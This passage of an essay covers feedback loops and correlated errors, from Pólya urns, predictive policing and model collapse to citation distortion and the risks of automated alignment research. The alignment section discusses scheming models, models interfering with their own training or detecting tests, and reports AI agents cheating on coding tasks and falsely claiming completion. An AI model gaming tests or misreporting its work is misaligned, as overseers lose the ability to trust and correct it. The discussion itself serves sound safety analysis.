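The expected long-run share of red is 1/2 at the start. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then contains two red balls and one blue, and the expected share rises to 2/3. Later draws change this figure, but their average effect is zero. The next draw, for example, raises it to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3. Later draws also matter much less. With 50 balls of each colour in the urn, a red draw raises the expected share only from 50% to about 50.5%.

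If each draw is a decision, and each red draw is a mistake that does one unit of harm, early mistakes add more expected harm than later ones. Over 1,000 draws, a red first draw adds 334 units of expected harm compared with a blue one. Drawing red instead of blue when the urn holds 50 of each adds about 10. An overseer who scored only local loss would record one unit for either mistake.

### Competing technologies and the QWERTY keyboard

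Both colours survive in a Pólya urn, but one option can drive out the others when there are increasing returns, meaning that each person who adopts an option makes it more valuable to the next. Arthur (1989) modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

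Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with numbers, in which some newcomers prefer technology A and others prefer B. A newcomer's preferred technology is worth 10 units and the other is worth 8, and each gains 0.1 units for every earlier adopter. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even newcomers who prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. One technology gains such a lead after about 440 adopters on average, and the order of arrival determines which one. In an early version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur compared such a market to a pencil balanced on its point. As A's lead grows, so does the subsidy needed to persuade a newcomer who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by 120 adopters, that subsidy must exceed 10 units.

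The worse option can also win. Suppose everybody values A at 10 units plus 0.1 for each person who has already chosen it, and B at 4 units plus 0.3 for each person who has already chosen it. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B never attracts a first adopter. A hundred people then receive 1,495 units in total, but would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that something similar happened to the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, who built an early typewriter in the 1860s, rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that avoided the jamming problem were appearing. Then the first teachers of touch typing used QWERTY. Typists learned it because most offices had it, which gave offices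 more reason to buy it. Changing a machine's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, so rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY too. By the mid-1890s the industry was locked into QWERTY, just as better mechanisms removed the original reason for the layout. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, recovered its cost within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments behind the dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that gave it an advantage of 2% to 6% at most.

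Liebowitz and Margolis also object more broadly that path dependence rarely does harm that anyone could have avoided. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often persist, and that some turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. They count a case as a market failure only if people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not. They argue that such cases are very hard to establish, and that somebody can usually profit by preventing them. In the example above, a seller of B could pay the first 20 adopters a total of about 63 units to choose B. Later adopters would then choose B without being paid, and the hundred adopters would together be 390 units better off.

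Laboratory experiments partly support this view. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a study by Hossain and Morgan in which subjects never got stuck on the inferior of two platforms in 60 trials. *Platform selection in the lab* (2014) replicated that result, but also found that subjects failed to coordinate after seemingly harmless changes to the payoffs. Efficiency also fell when the inferior platform began with a monopoly.

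Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight, so nobody was able to correct them. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win. The keyboard therefore seems to be good evidence for path dependence but not for harm. But the objection assumes that people can find out which option is better, and they often can't when a system's own decisions determine what data it collects.

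### Predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that directs police patrols using past crime records. Officers can discover crime only where they go, so records build up fastest in places that already have the most patrols.

Their simplest model is a Pólya urn with one officer and two neighbourhoods, each represented by a colour. Each day the officer draws a ball from the urn and visits the neighbourhood that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the records at the start, and collecting more data does not lead the system to estimate equal rates.

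Unequal rates have a stronger effect. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the neighbourhood with 11%. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would give that neighbourhood about 52% of visits. Measuring regret might not reveal the problem. If the loss is the number of visits that find no crime, the best fixed decision is to always visit the 11% neighbourhood, which is what the system ends up doing.

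Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 7 in another, although estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols were proportional to drug use, 61% would go to the area with more records, but the model converged on sending all of them there. Reports from residents weaken the feedback because they do not depend on where patrols go. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the paper's formula gives that area about 66% of patrols, which is much closer to 61% but still too high.

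The proposed correction discards a larger share of the incidents that officers discover in heavily patrolled areas. Let x be the share of visits to neighbourhood A, and let a and b be the chances of finding crime on a visit to A and B. The original model adds records for A at a rate of xa and for B at a rate of (1 − x)b, so existing patrols distort the comparison between the neighbourhoods. The corrected model keeps each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of visits. The rates become x(1 − x)a and x(1 − x)b, so their ratio is a to b whatever x is.

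For example, if officers visit A 900 times and B 100 times, and find crime on 20% of visits to each, they record 180 incidents in A and 20 in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves 18 from each.

The correction also worked on a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Ensign and colleagues ran each simulation 300 times, with each run covering a year and PredPol retraining every day on the previous 180 days of records. With the correction, patrol shares fluctuated around the true crime rates, whereas without it they varied widely between runs and did not converge on those rates. Daily retraining alone did not prevent the problem, because the new records came from patrols that the previous model had directed.

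This remedy discards 164 of the 200 incidents in the example above, and it works only while officers still visit both neighbourhoods. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if they don't. If officers recorded minor offences in one neighbourhood and ignored them in the other, the corrected system would treat the difference in recording as a difference in crime.

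### Predictions that change the outcome

In the policing model, patrols affect the records but not the amount of crime. Researchers use the term performative prediction when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank might charge higher interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest causes some borrowers to default. Suppose the actual default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. A bank that predicts 4% observes 6%. It retrains, predicts 6%, observes 7%, and so on towards 8%. A bank that starts by predicting 12% observes 10%, then 9%, and also approaches 8%.

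Retraining removes the initial error in both cases. At 8%, however, the model's predictions are perfectly accurate even though they cause half of the defaults, so retraining has no error left to correct. If each predicted percentage point instead added 1.1 points to the actual rate, the rate would keep rising until every borrower defaulted.

### Model collapse

Generative models can also be trained on earlier models' output, since developers collect text and images from an internet that increasingly contains it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting damage model collapse. Models first lose rare cases. Later, their output may barely resemble the original data, often with much less variety.

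Random sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the phrase, in which case no later model can learn it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if such losses continue, even models that learn their data perfectly eventually produce only one output.

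They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, training each version on text generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. When the versions kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34. When each version kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

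Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most studies of model collapse replace the old data in every generation, whereas on the internet new text is added to the old. The Pólya urn shows why the difference matters. The old balls stay in the urn, so each new ball changes the mixture less than the one before, and the share of each colour settles. If the player instead emptied the urn every round and refilled it by sampling from the previous round's colours, one colour would eventually disappear.

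Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple linear models. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds one unit of error, for a total of 100 units after 100 generations. If data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² units, and the total never exceeds 1.65. This limit depends on keeping the original data. If the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, generation i adds 1/i units, so the total reaches about 5.2 units after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

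Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Language models with up to 125 million parameters got no worse over successive generations when data accumulated, but models that generated faces slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

Later papers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for linear models, showing that accumulating data avoids collapse with probability one and not only on average. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes research arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and another result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a small proportion of synthetic data did significant damage in some studies, while others avoided collapse completely. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in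 Diffusion Models* (2026), errors in a common type of image generator kept accumulating when only 10% of each generation's data was fresh.

Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict, and argues that popular accounts have oversimplified the threat. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, use the term only when error grows without limit, so they would not apply it to an error that levels off at 1.65 times its original size. That error would still be a loss to someone who wanted a model as good as one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the definition should concern the chance that a single sequence of training runs goes wrong, because developers cannot afford to repeat the sequence and average the results.

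Developers therefore seem able to prevent the worst outcome by keeping enough real data, but the amount they need varies. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the dataset grows. Rare cases can still disappear when the average error is bounded, as the missing glasses show.

### The lock-in hypothesis

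Users of AI systems can be part of the loop too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn beliefs from their users, reinforce those beliefs in conversation, and then learn them again. They expect this loop to eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

A mathematical model of this feedback has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who all estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, every user takes a new, unbiased measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the adviser's estimate. The adviser combines the users' estimates. Users and adviser weight each other's estimates by stated precision multiplied by a trust factor, which is λ₁ for the adviser's trust in a user and λ₂ for a user's trust in the adviser. Users treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate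 already includes their own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust factors in the two directions. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of converging on the truth is zero. When trust is equal in both directions, the critical trust factor is about 0.1 for 100 users and about 0.001 for a million.

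Each round trip from the users to the adviser and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by the product. If the product is 1.1, a hundred round trips multiply the weight by about 14,000. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh the old evidence, so chance errors in the earliest measurements determine the final belief. If the product is 0.9, the old evidence loses weight with each trip and new measurements outweigh it.

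The result is more worrying because no participant in this model is biased or dishonest. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large group does not automatically cause lock-in. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users. It is still unclear how these factors interact with the feedback loop.

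Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that summarised the group's opinions. The group converged near one extreme on every topic. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. Using the same model in every role may also have made agreement easier.

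Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. On this main measure, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the updates. A separate analysis of the most active users estimated that updates lowered all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

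Qiu and colleagues say these findings partially support their hypothesis, and even that partial support depends on assumptions they could not test. Other changes might have coincided with the updates, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on these conversations. A fall in diversity is also a much weaker effect than lock-in, and it may have happened because users learned which tasks the chatbot did well.

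### When retraining corrects an error

Feedback corrects or amplifies an error depending on how much of the error returns in the next round. Suppose an error of 1 unit in one round produces an error of g units in the next. The error shrinks if g is less than 1 and grows if g is greater than 1. In the bank example, g was 0.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ has the same role in the model of users and their adviser. In a Pólya urn, g is exactly 1 on average, so an early imbalance neither grows nor fades.

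Information that does not depend on the system's earlier output helps keep g below 1. As a rough example, suppose each generation of a model adds 1 unit of new error and inherits a fraction of the old error equal to the synthetic share of its data. The total error levels off at 10 units with 10% fresh data and at 2 units with 50%. The fresh information does not have to come directly from people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying the data learns only from stable sources.

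In Christiano's argument, the overseer has to supply this independent information. An overseer who relies on the system's summaries and advice supplies less of it, so the training signal carries more of each error back into the system.

Frequent retraining makes an error shrink or grow faster. The error halves in about seven rounds if g is 0.9 and doubles in about seven if g is 1.1. Seven rounds take about a day and a half for a system that retrains every five hours, as Cursor's Composer sometimes does.

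## Correlated errors that misdirect a field of research

Errors in a field of research can also carry into later work, because scientists learn from one another's papers. The local loss from a wrong paper is the time and money that went into it. The full marginal loss also includes the later studies that build on it, the grants that follow it and the better ideas that nobody pursues in the meantime. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* (2019) points out that an invalid finding matters little if everyone ignores it. An invalid finding that a field accepts can absorb huge amounts of effort and grant money, as mistaken claims about stress and ulcers did.

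Scientists usually guard against errors by waiting for several studies to agree. Agreement protects them less when the studies' errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as the same method or assumption.

### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

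Only ten of these papers contained experimental data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, but they all came from the same laboratory and had major technical weaknesses, including reagents that did not clearly distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to experimental data. The reputation of the laboratories doesn't explain this imbalance, because the laboratory that produced the four supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones.

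Papers without data on the claim did most to spread it. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of citations leading from one paper to the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. There were 28 critical paths. About 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by one research group.

Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as support for the claim, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. Other authors stated as fact that β amyloid appears before other signs of the disease, citing papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis. Greenberg also obtained nine grant proposals funded by the US National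 Institutes of Health (NIH) and found biased or inaccurate citation in eight.

Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did not test whether it was true. But in a simulated network where authors cited critical evidence as readily as supportive evidence, both sides gained similar authority. The apparent consensus therefore came more from citation habits than from the data. A reader who counted papers would have seen a large literature that agreed, although the supporting evidence came from one laboratory.

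Other fields have similar problems. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014) describes a network of studies on lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer has spread. These studies cited one another heavily, while an article questioning whether the surgery worked received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) applied network analysis to figures about food and water, using 2,926 documents for the water claim alone.

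### When journals leave out negative results

A false claim can also become established even if nobody misquotes a source. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that keeps testing one claim until it is confident enough to accept or reject it. Members update their beliefs after each published result, correctly allowing for how often tests go wrong but not for the negative results that are never published.

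Suppose a test supports a false claim 5% of the time and fails to support a true one 40% of the time. A positive result is 12 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies readers' odds in favour of the claim by 12. A negative result divides those odds by about 2.4. If scientists test a false claim 200 times, they get about 10 positive results and 190 negative ones. If journals publish all the positive results but only 10% of the negative ones, readers see 10 positives and 19 negatives, and their odds rise by a factor of about 4,500. If journals publish 20% of the negatives, readers see 38 negatives, and their odds fall by a factor of about 3,000.

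Nissen and colleagues found a similar threshold. With these error rates and a high standard of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. In practice, their relative chance can be lower. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another 5 were published as positive.

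Demanding more evidence may not help. If the average published result favours a false claim, additional results move readers further in the wrong direction. In a model of a research community, a stricter standard of proof makes the community more likely to accept a false claim when tests support false claims 25% of the time and journals publish fewer than about 30% of negative results.

The results are also partly encouraging. In the model, the community nearly always accepts true claims, and in many cases it accepts far fewer false ones if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains support. This may happen in practice, because a negative result is more surprising when most people believe the claim. However, the model assumes that different tests err independently, so it doesn't cover cases where one mistake affects them all.

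### The disputed influence of a retracted amyloid paper

In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a form of amyloid called Aβ*56 impaired memory in rats. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. According to *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024), some figures showed signs of excessive manipulation, and the data could not be verified from the surviving records. Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, one did not reply, and Lesné disagreed with it.

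In *Blots on a Field?*, Piller (2022) presented the case that the paper had misdirected Alzheimer's research. It had been cited about 2,300 times, and only four other basic research reports on the disease since 2006 had been cited more. Over the same period, annual NIH funding for studies of amyloid oligomers, the small soluble clusters to which Aβ*56 belongs, rose from almost nothing to $287 million. The neuroscientist Thomas Südhof told Piller that the immediate damage was wasted funding and "wasted thinking", because people had used the results as a starting point for their own experiments.

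Selkoe and Cummings, in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, replied that the paper had little or no effect on the main theory of the disease. They wrote that researchers had found by 2008 that they could not replicate it, and that no drug in development specifically targeted Aβ*56. In Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* (2022), the researcher Mathias Jucker said that the field would have developed the same way without the paper, since many others also pointed to oligomers. Matthew Schrag, the neuroscientist who reported the suspect images to the NIH and the journals, called such denials "silly" in a letter published by Retraction Watch (2025). Schrag counted 256 citations of the paper in 2020 and 2021 alone, and showed that some of the people now playing down its influence had cited it.

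Citations show that scientists used the paper, but not what they would have done without it. Many of the passages Schrag quotes cite it among several papers on oligomers, so their arguments would have stood without it. The growth in funding could also have had other causes. The paper's marginal effect on the main theory was therefore probably modest, though it may well have wasted the time of laboratories that went looking for Aβ*56.

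The case is better evidence of how slowly a field corrects itself. Alzforum reports that many researchers failed to replicate the finding and that most of them did not publish the failure. Dennis Selkoe published his in 2008, but the retraction came 16 years later.

### Automated alignment research

AI companies may soon rely on AI agents for much of their alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment could therefore affect every later one.

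The paper assumes the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argues that the plan could still lead people to deploy a dangerous model. Much of the work consists of tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The paper does not cover the danger of agents that deliberately withhold useful advice, which the proposal for unexploitable search addresses.

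A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. Few people could write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can recognise one. It is much harder to judge whether an honesty test is any evidence of how a highly capable model will behave when it could do serious harm. Researchers cannot safely give the model that opportunity, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models or measurements of a model's internal activity, and decide how far the results apply.

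If people make systematic mistakes in these decisions, agents that learn from their feedback will make them too. Some mistakes will be in single pieces of research, such as an experiment that does not measure what its designers think it does. Others will arise when people or agents combine results that are individually sound but less independent than they appear.

Human research has both problems, but the paper gives several reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones the judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under study that it is being tested. Reviewers may not think to check for such mistakes, and they will have less time to check anything as the volume of research grows. Eventually, some arguments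 may use concepts that people cannot follow.

Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. If they start to design both the measures of alignment and the methods for improving it, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on that measure.

These arguments are mostly about what could happen, and the evidence so far is limited. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Agents do sometimes misreport their work, then, but many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Human scientists also feel pressure to look convincing, because they write for the approval of reviewers and funders, as the grant proposals Greenberg studied show. The stronger reason for concern is that one model could do research that many laboratories with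 different habits and assumptions would otherwise do.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose ten studies test whether a new model is safe, and all ten come out "safe". Each had a 0.9 chance of that result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it is not. Each result therefore favours safety by 3 to 1, and if the studies' errors are independent, the ten together favour it by 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

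Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes every one of them come out "safe", whatever the truth. The probability of ten "safe" results is then

- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.381 if the model is safe, and
- 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.050 if it is not.

The evidence now favours safety by only about 7.6 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should still assign a 12% chance that the model is unsafe, compared with about 0.002% if the errors were independent.

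More studies of the same kind do not solve the problem, as the table shows.

| Studies, all "safe" | Odds for safety if errors are independent | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

The odds in the last column fall after five studies because even a safe model should produce an "unsafe" result about one time in ten. A long run of perfect agreement suggests that the studies could not have come out any other way. If one of the ten had come out "unsafe", the odds for safety would be much higher, about 2,800 to 1, because in this example the false assumption would have prevented that result. A real flaw might affect only nine studies out of ten, so a single "unsafe" result would be less reassuring in practice.

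Varying the assumptions behind the studies helps more than adding studies. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 5% chance of being false in the same way, ten "safe" results would favour safety by about 136 to 1.

To make such a calculation, people need to know which studies share a weakness. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that errors can be correlated across a group of studies even if they are independent in any two of them. Suppose three studies each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong ones is always odd. The errors in any two are independent, but all three studies are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study based on the assumption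 that models cannot do this may fail at once.

A company could reduce the difficulty by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice. Debate, the method behind the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, still lacks a satisfactory way to combine answers to smaller questions when those answers are uncertain and their errors are correlated. Developers could also train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would still need some way to check the harder work.

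The paper suggests studying these methods on problems with known answers. Researchers could give agents the early notes from a finished project that the agents have never seen, then compare the agents' conclusions with the project's actual ones. They could also test directly whether agents can forecast groups of related events.

### What self-correction requires

One objection is that science corrects its own mistakes. Colin Masters, an Alzheimer's researcher, told Alzforum that the amyloid affair was a good example of this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* agrees that most of science corrects itself. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The paper adds that correction works less well in fields such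 as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

An error gets corrected only if someone runs a test that can reveal it and other people hear about the result. A company that automates its research could report results more completely than academic journals do, because it can record every experiment its agents run, including the failures. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, that would remove the main cause of false beliefs. But a complete record would not expose an assumption that makes every experiment come out "safe". To find such an assumption, the company would need some researchers or methods that do not depend on it.

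Correction also takes time, so it works only if the error does no irreparable harm before someone finds it. Physicists who believed in the aether wasted some effort, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone noticed the mistake. The danger is smaller with weaker models, because people can observe their failures and learn from them. The paper describes misalignment in the models of May 2026 as often easy to catch, but expresses doubt that methods tested on such models will keep working on models that surpass human ability.

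### Whether AI narrows research

If AI leads scientists towards the same topics and methods, their errors are more likely to be correlated. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), looked for such convergence in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that applied AI methods. They used a second model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how far groups of papers extended from their centres.

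Groups of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than groups of other papers, with a difference in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds" around popular topics. If scientists working on the same problem rarely engage with each other's work, they may be slower to notice each other's mistakes.

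Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data mattered more to the narrowing than other factors they considered, since AI methods are easiest to apply where data is plentiful. The narrowing did not seem to follow from a topic's popularity or funders' priorities.

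Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish that AI caused the narrowing. The 4.63% difference is small, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so any effect on science as a whole must have been slight. Most of the data predate large language models, and the study leaves out computer science, where most alignment research takes place.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found the opposite effect in one field. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, gave biologists information about many proteins whose structures nobody had determined. Basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins with known structures, although early drug development has not yet increased in the same way. The two findings are compatible if scientists favour topics with available data, since AI may then concentrate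 research when it analyses existing data and spread it out when it supplies missing data.

In alignment research, the easiest data to collect is on what models do in tests, and it is much harder to learn how they would behave if they could do serious harm. If agents all favor questions with easily collected data, they will produce many more studies of test behavior, and those studies are likely to share assumptions about what a test can reveal.

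### Comprehension audits

Even varied research offers little protection if nobody understands it well enough to notice a flaw. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a check on this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They note that AI already writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were growing in code while receiving fewer human review comments per line.

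In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They question the people responsible, who must explain the work without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. No one person has to understand everything, but somebody on the team must understand each key aspect. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

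Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to improve people's habits. They cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully. They also cite a randomised trial in which software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

Audits of a sample are better at finding widespread ignorance than a single important mistake. If no one understands a fifth of a company's projects, 20 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one such project. If the problem lies in one project out of 1,000, the same 20 audits have only a 2% chance of reaching it. Auditors can improve those odds by choosing the most important work, if they can tell which work that is.

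Under the proposal, a team also needs a thorough grasp of a project's design, process and code, but only good familiarity with its main findings and the analysis of results. The team does not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can reliably do so. Yet the hardest errors to detect in automated alignment research are likely to be in the interpretation of results, where a team can understand every step and still share a false assumption with its auditors. In the example of the ten studies, the team could pass an audit on each one without anybody asking whether a single mistake could have produced all ten results.

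## Gradual damage to institutions and public trust

People who can explain every part of their work may still get used to its warning signs. Their institution can then cause a disaster or lose the public's trust through decisions that each looked minor and often followed the rules. Much of what researchers know about this comes from accidents that did not involve AI.

### Normalised deviance and drift towards failure

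The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings failed to seal. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design was not supposed to allow any such damage, but they studied it, concluded that a safety margin remained, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

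The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the people involved were mostly following procedures and did not think they were gambling with lives. Every safe flight made the damage seem more normal. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but NASA managers challenged their evidence and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice. NASA had stopped comparing the damage with its original standard, much like reviewers who compare each version of a website only with the one before.

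Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) gives a more general model. An organisation faces two obvious limits: it goes bankrupt if it spends too much, and it exhausts its staff if it demands too much work. So managers keep cutting costs, and staff keep finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits push the organisation towards a third limit, beyond which accidents happen, and often nobody knows where that limit is until someone crosses it.

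Rasmussen warned that several layers of protection can hide this drift, because removing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a factory has 100 dangerous faults a year and four independent checks, each of which misses 10% of them. About one fault in 10,000 gets past all four checks, so the factory can expect one accident a century. If managers drop one check, they can expect an accident every ten years, but there is still a 90% chance that the next year will pass without one. If nothing goes wrong that year, they may feel safe dropping another check, after which they can expect an accident every year.

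Both accounts are based on past disasters. Many organisations tolerate small deviations for decades without an accident, so these cases show how drift can happen but not how often it leads to disaster.

### Robodebt and the averaging rule

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that did much of its damage through official letters about debts of a few thousand dollars. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA.

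People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the department looked for overpayments by comparing these reports with tax office data averaged over the whole year. In effect, it divided each person's annual earnings by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

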